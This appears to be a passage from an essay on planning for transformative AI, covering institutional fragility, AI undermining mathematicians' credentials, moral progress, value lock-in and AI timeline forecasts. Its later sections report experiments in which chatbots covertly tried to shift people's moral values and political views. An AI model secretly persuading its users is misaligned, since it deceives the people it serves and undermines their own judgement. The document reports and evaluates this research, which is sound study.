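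That result sounds worse than it is. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, reexamined the same proposals and found that the rich and the middle class had agreed on about 90 percent of them. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more than half the time. Kulveit and colleagues concede in a footnote that institutions do not satisfy people completely. 80,000 Hours defends the claim by pointing out that humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

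Why citizens get the policies they want matters more to a planner than how often they get them. If average citizens mostly get their way because the rich happen to agree with them, they are vulnerable to anything that divides the two groups. AI could do that by moving income from wages to capital. An owner of AI shares might then have little interest in good public schools or a high minimum wage, and the past rate of agreement would be a poor guide to the future.

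### Promises that outlast their makers

Plans often depend on a particular organisation keeping a promise, and few depend on the whole political system. The organisation can keep its promise only if it still exists and someone can enforce the promise.

Companies often fail this test even without AI. *The mortality of companies* (2015), by Madeleine Daepp and colleagues, covers more than 25,000 North American companies that were publicly listed between 1950 and 2009. About half of them disappeared within a decade of any given date, whatever their age. At that rate, a listed company has a 1 in 8 chance of lasting another thirty years. Many of the companies that disappeared had merged with others. A buyer usually takes on a company's debts and contracts, but it can much more easily drop a voluntary pledge, such as the supermarkets' promise about eggs.

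Institutions can fail to meet even their legal obligations when they run out of money. The carmaker Studebaker closed its main American factory in 1963 with too little money in its pension fund. About 4,000 workers between the ages of 40 and 59 received roughly 15 percent of the pensions they had earned. Congress created federal pension insurance in 1974, and since then private pensions have depended less on a single employer's survival.

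AI could shorten the lives of companies by letting new competitors grow faster. It could also make it harder to say who is responsible for work done by AI. Academic publishers have already faced this question, because an author vouches for a paper and answers for its errors. According to the blog post *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), most publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors because the tools cannot take responsibility. The post also discusses a proof whose only listed author is the company OpenAI. Unlike an AI tool, a company can correct a paper or be sued, but only while it exists. If several companies' AI agents negotiate and carry out a contract, a planner should find out in advance which person or company a court would hold liable.

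Some promises are more secure because the people who made them gave up the power to reverse them. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) observe in *Mathematics of the Future* that donors have endowed many university posts specifically for mathematics, and that universities generally cannot spend the money on anything else. This gives mathematicians some protection, but such money can outlast its purpose, as the endowment with the 40-year rule might.

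### Rules that arrive too late

Regulators can be too slow even when they keep to their normal timetable. Suppose a pension regulator collects data once a year, consults for six months and allows schemes two years to adjust. Its response could take three and a half years, by which time a practice that doubles every year would be about 11 times as common as when it began.

Real delays can be longer. The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, in January 2012, and companies didn't have to comply until May 2018. Anything that doubled every year would have grown about eightyfold in that time. Kulveit and colleagues add that rules lag unevenly. Firms that employ people face minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes, while firms that use AI face few equivalent costs, which gives them an extra reason to automate.

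Governments can also act quickly. Britain introduced its emergency coronavirus law on 19 March 2020 and passed it within a week, because ministers and voters could see the danger. If AI causes a sudden disruption, legislators may respond just as fast. Gradual disempowerment would be harder to respond to, because it might never become an obvious emergency.

Many laws don't need to change. A rule that whoever causes damage must pay for it applies to new machines as well as old ones, though courts may have to decide who counts as having caused the damage. Plans that rely on broad principles like this are safer than plans that rely on a detailed list of regulated products.

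Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI partly because it could write and apply new regulations almost instantly. But rules that change daily would be hard for people to follow or challenge. A planner who expects AI to fix slow regulation is also assuming that someone will still check the rules.

### When a proof stopped showing who could do mathematics

Plans also depend on signals of competence, such as degrees, publications and references. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that a signal works if people who lack the ability find it harder to produce. AI can remove that difficulty, and it did so in mathematics within a year.

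Until recently, a good paper was strong evidence that its author could do research. Etingof and Gerovitch, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, report that AI can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on one day in October 2026. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error.

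Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August. By late November it was about half, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). These figures cover only disclosed use, so they may have risen partly because more authors began to report what they were already doing. Much of the use was also minor, and in August only 6 percent of papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

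Even so, employers now have much less reason to trust a paper as evidence of ability. If a share *p* of candidates are able, and a strong paper comes from a share *a* of the able candidates and a share *b* of the others, the chance that a candidate with a strong paper is able is

*pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)*.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a fifth of candidates are able, and that 80 percent of them and 10 percent of the others have a strong paper. A candidate with a strong paper then has a 67 percent chance of being able. If AI raises those shares to 95 and 80 percent, the chance drops to 23 percent, hardly better than the 20 percent from choosing at random. A signal can therefore stop working even though more of the able candidates have it than before.

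In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using famous problems as a benchmark. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying it until students could learn it. The medallists fear that AI will produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, and that students will lose the problems they used to train on. They expect other professions to face the same difficulty.

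The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, illustrates their point. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it in November after working with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at a line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. The check established that the hypothesis is true, but it could not help anyone understand why. Five days later the proof had a version of 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours to read at the same speed, so people may still come to understand it.

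Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will look weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that mathematicians have changed their standards of proof and understanding before. They came to accept proofs that relied on computers, and one proof so long that no single person can fully absorb it. This is a good answer to the fear that mathematics will lose its purpose. But it doesn't show that a proof will remain a signal of its author's ability, as it was in those earlier cases, because people still did most of the work then.

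Mathematicians have responded quickly. Etingof and Gerovitch want universities to stop hiring on the basis of papers alone and also weigh talks, discussion and oral examination. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals should require authors to describe their use of AI in detail. The international body for mathematicians has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which reserves authorship for people. But these remedies take time that nobody needed to spend before. To find out how authors were reporting their use of AI, Hendrik De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, opened every new paper in two fields for a week, as he describes in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026).

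One dispute over the use of AI in mathematics ended within weeks. In August, students at the California Institute of Technology announced a "Mathathon" at which 100 teams would use AI to work on unsolved problems. About 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it, and about as many people applied to take part or judge. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that two professors persuaded the sides to talk, and by late September they had agreed that teams would look for better proofs of known results instead. The original sponsors, OpenAI and Anthropic, had withdrawn by then, but a nonprofit and a trading firm replaced them.

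Larger institutions will probably find it harder to adapt. The Mathathon's organisers and critics shared a goal, unlike supporters and opponents of a new road. Mathematicians can also use a computer to check whether a proof is correct, but no program can settle whether a court's judgment was fair or a charity's report was honest. But governments and large companies can afford more staff to do the checking, and their procedures already include interviews, inspections and sworn evidence.

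The events of 2026 are weak evidence about gradual disempowerment, because mathematicians still have their jobs and people still run the universities that employ them. They are better evidence about how fast a signal of ability can fail. For each signal they rely on, planners can ask how much effort someone without that ability would now need to produce it. If the university in the earlier example chooses its scholars by their essays, it could interview applicants instead. Interviewing 300 applicants for half an hour each would take 150 hours.

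## Checking the assumption that moral progress will continue

Many long-term plans leave problems for later generations to fix. A foundation may invest its money for fifty years because its trustees expect people to know by then what most deserves it. A legislature may put off a question it cannot settle. The American constitution, drafted in 1787, barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and several of its framers expected slavery to die out. Congress's ban took effect on the first day the constitution allowed. But the number of enslaved people grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, and slavery ended only after a civil war.

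Such plans assume that later generations will hold better values and correct earlier mistakes. This assumption has two versions, which planners easily confuse. The egg campaign depends on public values continuing to move towards more concern for hens. The foundation depends on people becoming better judges, even where they would disagree with its founders. If people in 2070 thought carefully and concluded that caged hens hardly suffer, the campaign's assumption would have failed, but the foundation's would have held.

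### Judging the past by the values it produced

Some improvements are only weak evidence that people's values have changed. In a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, a 2018 book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, Gibbard distinguishes welcome changes in people's lives, such as the fall in extreme poverty, from changes in what people think is right. The abolition of slavery, the spread of human rights and the growing weight of animal welfare in public policy are changes of the second kind.

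We would find it hard to be neutral about that second group. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that modern people are bound to approve of the changes that formed their own views. If Nazi Germany had won the Second World War, people raised under its values might also believe that the past century had brought moral progress.

A planner can partly avoid this problem by using a standard older than the change. In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. By that standard, abolition was progress, but farming has got worse. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and they now kill more than 70 billion land animals a year. Concern for animals has grown over the same period, so a charity that tracked only public opinion would miss the increase in cruelty.

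Survey evidence is also mixed. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the World Values Survey, in which people in industrial and then post-industrial societies tend to put less weight on tradition and more on self-expression. But Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who analysed the same survey in 2024, found that countries' values had moved further apart since 1981, especially on tolerance and self-expression.

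### Five explanations of past progress

Whether moral progress continues depends on what caused it. One explanation is that people reasoned better. Buchanan and Powell stress people's ability to spell out the rules they follow, criticise them and change them. Gibbard, reviewing their book, finds their history of abolition largely convincing, since thinking about what slavery was like for the enslaved helped to turn people against it. Brownstein and Kelly, also reviewing the book, find this explanation too intellectual. They think that customs and institutions developed over thousands of generations had prepared people for such arguments.

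Buchanan and Powell also argue that concern for outsiders spreads only in favourable conditions. They think evolution gave people something like a switch. Signs of danger, such as disease, hostile groups or competition for food, make people restrict their concern to their own group, and safety lets them extend it. The switch responds to how dangerous life seems, so a demagogue can flip it even in a rich and peaceful country. The philosopher Hanno Sauer objects that this concedes too much to the conservatives whom Buchanan and Powell set out to refute. If people include outsiders only when life is easy, he argues, human nature does limit moral progress in the hard times when outsiders most need help. Sauer would rather build institutions that protect outsiders however people feel about them. His advice is useful to planners because AI could make a country richer while making its people feel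 less secure.

Two other explanations rely less on people's moral sense. Liberal values may have spread because liberal societies did better economically. Or their spread may have been a single wave of change, and a different one could easily have happened instead. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had begun in China.

Many of the people who suffered wrongs organised, protested and went on strike until others gave way. Chickens cannot do that, and neither could a digital mind (a conscious computer program) if its designers had trained it to enjoy serving people and never complain. Still, victims have sometimes made gains without campaigning. For example, Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, eleven years before it voted to abolish slavery in most of its empire.

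| Explanation of past progress | What AI could change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| People reasoned better and learned more | Anyone can ask AI to find errors in their views | Progress continues, fastest where people use AI to test their opinions instead of defending them |
| Life became safer and richer | Output grows, but many people fear for their jobs | Concern for outsiders follows people's sense of security, whatever happens to average income |
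| Liberal societies did better economically | Wealth depends less on free and educated workers | Liberal values lose an advantage, and illiberal countries keep up |
| The people wronged campaigned | Strikes lose force, and some new victims cannot protest | Progress continues for groups with other forms of influence and stalls for animals and digital minds |
| One wave of change happened to win | AI starts another wave | Values follow whoever leads the transition, and the past trend is no guide |

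Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect progress to continue through the transition. The explanations can all be partly true, and their importance varies from one campaign to another. The egg campaign could be set back badly if shoppers came to feel poor or threatened, but it wouldn't be affected if strikes stopped working, because it never depended on protests by the animals themselves.

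### Why present agreement may not last

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill give four reasons why advanced technology may end this agreement.

The first is that these goods are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that people should get what they want will both pay for hospitals. Once everyone is healthy and technology can reshape minds, the person who values only pleasure may favour unbroken bliss with hardly any wishes left, which the other would consider a disaster.

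People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Groups that no longer needed their neighbours' trade or goodwill would feel less pressure to conform.

People also haven't yet thought very hard about ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot. Two walkers whose paths differ by ten degrees are less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after a hundred miles. AI could take people's ethical thinking much further, and so move their views further apart, especially if people could also alter their own minds.

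People who agree on the most urgent problems may still disagree on the rest. Two groups might both want to cure disease and then end poverty, and discover only afterwards that they want incompatible things.

The comparison with walkers assumes that reflection has no destination. If careful thought led everyone towards the same right answer, more reflection would bring people together. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore consider what would happen with and without moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. If such truths exist, they would probably strike most people as strange, and people might learn them without acting on them. If believing them did force people to act, some would avoid finding out, much as people avoid a lecture on how much they should give to charity. If there are no such truths, nothing would draw people with different starting points to the same views. Even two people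 who cared only about pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of mind should have them.

### Why better advice may not settle the matter

AI advisers could reason about ethics better than any person and still leave people divided. Advisers that started from different intuitions and weighed them by different methods could reach different conclusions without making a mistake. Many people would also limit what they ask, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, but seldom whether it is wrong.

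Other people may not want to act on the conclusions they would reach through reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying a birthday present for their partner but suspects that, after years of reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead. Few people would cancel the present for that reason. An adviser could try to explain the argument, but the listener might lack the concepts to understand it, as a Sumerian priest would if someone tried to explain online privacy.

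How much this matters depends on how much agreement a plan needs. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether humanity will achieve most of the value it could, and think only a narrow range of futures would qualify. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that the future, if humanity survives, will on average be worth 5 to 10 percent of the best achievable. A foundation needs much less than the best achievable. It will have been right to wait if its trustees in 2070 judge somewhat better than today's trustees would, and if the gain outweighs the good it could have done in the meantime. The argument is therefore weak evidence against modest progress on familiar problems such as disease. It is more worrying for questions that technology creates, such as how to treat digital minds, because people have no history of agreement to rely on.

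### The case for optimism

Many moral disputes are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. AI could help settle such disputes, and could point out errors in reasoning that people accept once they see them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect both factual errors and errors in reasoning to become rarer.

Wealth could also make people more generous. Suppose someone gets ln(*c*) units of value from spending *c* dollars on themselves, and one millionth of a unit from every dollar they give away. The last dollar they spend on themselves is worth about 1/*c*, which drops below one millionth once *c* passes a million, so they keep the first million dollars and give away the rest. With an income of $50,000 they give nothing, and with $100 million they give 99 percent.

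People who become very rich may not give much of their wealth to good causes. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. People can always find new things to want for themselves, especially if they compete with each other. And someone who gives away a fortune may give it to a bad cause.

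Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in trade between groups with different values. Someone who cares about animals could pay a shop to sell meat substitutes more cheaply. In a much richer future, people who love nature might keep the Earth as it is while others fill distant galaxies with happy beings, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. A minority that cared about digital minds could pay the majority to treat those minds well. AI could help by finding these trades and making contracts that nobody can break.

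Bargaining is a better reason for hope than universal agreement, since it needs only some people to care about the right things. But those people must have something to trade, so a small group with all the power could ignore them. A majority could also ban what a minority values most. People could also use threats to bargain. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless those who do care hand over money. If AI makes promises unbreakable, it may also make such threats unbreakable.

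### Value lock-in

Moral progress would also stop if one set of values became permanent. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, examines how this could happen with AI that can do the work of government. It defines lock-in as the point when the range of values that powerful people or AI systems might ever adopt shrinks sharply and is very unlikely to widen again. Society could still change after lock-in, since the surviving values could include rules for their own revision.

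MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a dominant government could use AI to keep its constitution in force. The government writes the constitution and trains an AI to understand and enforce it. It gives that AI control of the police and army, which are by then mostly machines, and stores copies of the AI in many places. When later versions learn and change, officials restart the original and ask it whether the newer versions still follow the constitution.

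Values have changed in the past partly because people died and their children thought differently. AI could weaken that process even without a dictator. Rulers might live much longer, people might choose their children's preferences, and most new minds might be AI systems whose makers chose their values. If moral progress, like science, depends on newcomers who never absorbed the old view, it could slow as people gain control over what newcomers believe.

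A regime would not need a perfect method for keeping power at the start. MacAskill suggests that rulers who are secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. The regime's chance of lasting depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10 percent in each period, the regime has a 59 percent chance of surviving the first five, which span 310 years, and it will certainly fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the regime has an 81 percent chance of lasting forever.

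In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of an earlier book by MacAskill, the economist Robin Hanson argues that living forever does not keep anyone's values fixed. Cities, firms and nations outlive their members, and their values still change. Software can be copied exactly, yet it stops working properly as the systems around it change. Hanson also doubts that any single power will take over the world, and he sees a greater danger in people who want to prevent lock-in. MacAskill hopes for a long period of worldwide reflection before humanity makes any irreversible choice, but Hanson thinks a body strong enough to hold everyone back for that long could impose its own values instead.

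MacAskill answers the point about history by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. Past regimes ended through the deaths of leaders, rebellion, foreign rivals and new technology, and AI could remove each of these causes. That is a fair reply to anyone who only extrapolates from history, but Hanson's point about software is harder to answer. An exact copy preserves the wording of a goal, but somebody has to apply that goal to cases its writers never imagined. The original AI would have to learn about the new world before it could judge such a case, and learning might change the AI.

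A planner doesn't need to decide whether values could stay fixed forever. If they froze for even forty years, the university's donors would never see their successors improve on those values.

### Can chatbots change what people value?

Two experiments published in 2026 seem to disagree about how easily AI can change people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight actions were on a scale from 1 to 9. One action was a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the action again. For four actions, the chatbot discussed the case and secretly tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs.

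When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who replied. When it argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 participants, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Views on how much punishment the person deserved hardly changed. Participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the other one, and Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them.

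The immediate effect looks real, but the evidence that it lasted is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle or past it, so this drift could look like persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing actions with similar starting ratings. Over the two weeks after the chats, high ratings in the cats-and-dogs group fell too, while those in the persuasion group stayed about where they were, so the gap between them narrowed. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about a case for five minutes. And Teng and colleagues chose actions of middling seriousness, about which people could easily change their minds, rather than grave wrongs such as murder.

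Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a much larger test in more ordinary conditions. They built their own chatbot service and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of this second group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

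The hidden campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about payments of $1,500 a month, these effects come to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign's effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

The hidden campaign failed partly because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people assigned to it saw nothing about basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. But even among those who did see the arguments, views shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open campaign. Users also rated the version that tried to persuade them as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend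 it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because both found that people change their answers after a conversation devoted to the subject. During the practice weeks, Velez and colleagues also paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. AI may be better at weakening people's confidence in their views than at strengthening it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident for up to 21 days, but attempts to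 make them more confident had no effect.

Velez and colleagues acknowledge that they could have overestimated or underestimated the chatbot's influence. They paid people to chat and picked a subject on which few Americans have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier. But they told the chatbot to be discreet and did not train it to persuade. A planner also has to consider changes that no experiment of this kind could detect. If every popular chatbot treated some practice as normal, there would be no unaffected group to compare. Eight weeks is also short compared with a childhood in which AI answers most of a child's questions. For now, the evidence suggests that secret instructions to a chatbot are a minor threat to public values over a few months, and that conversations people choose to have about moral questions could matter much more.

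### When good behaviour undermines good motives

AI could also affect values without persuading anyone. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a world in which people send AI agents to deal with each other. Each agent can cooperate or cheat. In the paper's numerical example, each side gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Some people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who value cooperation for its own sake but cooperate only if the other side is at least 50 percent likely to do the same.

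Suppose that 40 percent of people are conditional cooperators and nobody can tell who they are. They all cheat, because the odds of meeting another one are too low. Then a "moral AI" that cannot cheat becomes available, and everyone can see who uses it. By Ao and Wu's formulas, 70 percent of the conditional cooperators adopt it, and the others cooperate when they meet it. Everyone is better off on average. But selfish people can safely cheat anyone who uses the moral AI, so they average 2.1 points, while the conditional cooperators average 1.3.

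Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common, because people imitate success or pass on their values. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls from 40 percent towards 17 percent, where nobody wants the moral AI and everybody cheats again. Without the moral AI, everyone would have cheated from the start, but the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 percent.

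The result depends on people meeting strangers at random and being unable to walk away. When Ao and Wu let people refuse to deal with anyone who lacks a moral AI, one possible outcome is that everyone adopts it, all earn 3 points and cooperative values survive. Other outcomes still favour the selfish. Real traders also have reputations and choose their partners, and nobody has tested the model against data. Still, the model shows why a planner should not infer values from behaviour alone. A charity might see AI shopping agents buying only cage-free eggs and conclude that people care more about hens, when the agents buy those eggs by default whether or not their users care.

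### Stating the assumption so that it can fail

"Future generations will be wiser" is too vague to test, so a planner can start by stating which version of the assumption the plan depends on. One test is whether the planner would accept later generations' careful judgement if it contradicted the planner's own view. If not, the plan depends on the planner's values lasting, and general evidence of moral progress doesn't show that they will.

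The egg campaign needs a claim about which way opinion will move, with a date and a price. One such claim is "In 2041, most adults in the countries where these chains trade will say that it is wrong to keep hens in cages, and will still say so when told that cage-free eggs cost a fifth more." The price matters because people can hold a value without being willing to pay for it. A second claim should cover how the hens are treated, since opinion and treatment have moved in opposite directions before.

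The foundation assumes that its future trustees will recognise a mistake, care enough to correct it and have the power to do so. In America, many people recognised that slavery was wrong long before anyone could end it. If the founders give the first condition an 80 percent chance, and each later condition an 80 percent chance if those before it hold, the chance that all three hold is about 51 percent. They may still decide to wait, but they should weigh that figure against the good that the money could do now.

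It is harder to check whether later trustees judge better or merely differently. The founders can help by writing down their answers to a few hard questions, with the facts and arguments behind them. If the trustees of 2050 reverse an answer, they can check whether they have found a factual error or a bad argument, or whether opinions have simply changed.

The foundation can also test now whether AI advice helps people agree. It could recruit 200 people who disagree about one of its questions and have each spend several hours with an AI adviser. Half would choose an adviser to suit their outlook, and the other half would get one instructed to challenge it. If neither half moved closer to agreement, the founders would have less reason to expect better advice to settle the question for their successors.

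## Estimating how long a plan will stay relevant

The supermarket chains' egg pledges are due in 2041, and the foundation's plan relies on its trustees in 2070. Whether either plan will still make sense by then depends largely on when transformative AI arrives and how much of the plan survives the transition. Nobody can reliably predict the date, but a planner can use existing forecasts to roughly estimate the yearly chance that a plan stops working, then check whether that chance would change which project to choose.

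### What the forecasts measure

The largest survey of AI researchers is Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which collected 2,778 responses in October 2023. The published version gives a 50 percent chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but it doesn't give the same chance that every occupation could be fully automated until 2116. Much of this 69-year difference probably comes from the wording, since occupations are made up of tasks. Slow adoption can't explain it, because both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. The 2047 date is also 13 years earlier than the one researchers gave in 2022.

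The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how a panel answered a more precise question in April and May 2026. To count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Multiplying the experts' conditional forecasts by that 80 percent gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039.

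The panel also estimated how much AI will have affected society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, a technology as important as electricity; 24 percent to level 9, one as important as agriculture; and 11 percent to level 10, something comparable to the rise of humans. Electricity falls short of the definition of transformative AI, so only levels 9 and 10 count, and together they imply roughly a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2040. That is higher than the chance the experts gave AGI by 2039. They may expect society to change a great deal before any system meets the strict definition of AGI.

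The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon becomes superhuman. In November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

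Only three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had reported that their dates had hardly changed. The group moved its dates mainly because METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. Under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4 percent. Evidence that surprising should change a forecast, but the dates could easily move again, because METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and the group has not yet worked out why its model was wrong.

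The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that so much disagreement calls for a wide range of dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away. Even forecasters with early dates tend to have wide ranges, so hearing only their most likely year can be badly misleading. Before the November update, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought 2028 was the single most likely year for AI to match top experts at almost all mental work, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would happen by then and a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 25 years.

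### How past forecasts have done

Most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

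Some forecasts held up better. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and by July they had raised their estimate to about 75 percent. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who took a forecasting survey in 2025 were about right on AI's test scores, but underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. These forecasters already expected human-level AI fairly soon, so they are not typical.

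Forecasters did much better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Planners therefore have good reason to move up their estimates of when AI will gain new capabilities, but much less reason to do the same for changes to ordinary life.

### Why society may change more slowly than AI

Specialists disagree about how quickly AI that could automate AI research would transform the economy. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute because some people expected such AI to have this effect and others doubted it. The survey included only eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, so it could describe the disagreement but was unlikely to settle it.

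Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI changes the world. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they criticise both those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and those who treat today's professions and rules as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask whether drug testing could also be made faster.

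Slow institutions are therefore less reassuring. If a plan is safe only because trials or courts take years, it assumes the delay will last, and capable people are trying to shorten it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier statement of the same view, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. Someone who accepts their view should still expect some long-term plans to fail.

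The pace will also differ between fields. A published proof stopped being good evidence of a mathematician's ability within a year, because AI could produce one and nobody had to build anything new. Hen farms change more slowly, since farmers have to replace sheds and equipment they expected to use for decades. A planner needs to estimate when the plan's own field will change, which could be well before or well after AI passes some general test of ability.

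### The obsolescence discount

An *obsolescence discount* reduces a plan's expected benefit each year to account for the chance that the world has changed and the plan no longer works. If that chance is *h* each year, the plan still works after *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*t*. At 10 percent a year, a plan has a 35 percent chance of still working after 10 years and 12 percent after 20.

This formula assumes that the transition will come eventually. If there is a chance *q* that it never comes, the probability that the plan is still relevant is

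*R(t) = q + (1 − q)(1 − h)^t*.

With *q* at 30 percent and *h* at 10 percent, the plan has a 54 percent chance of being relevant after 10 years and 39 percent after 20. The egg pledges have a 44 percent chance of still mattering when they come due in 15 years, compared with 21 percent if a transition is certain. If nothing has changed after 20 years, a planner should raise the chance that no transition is coming from 30 to 78 percent.

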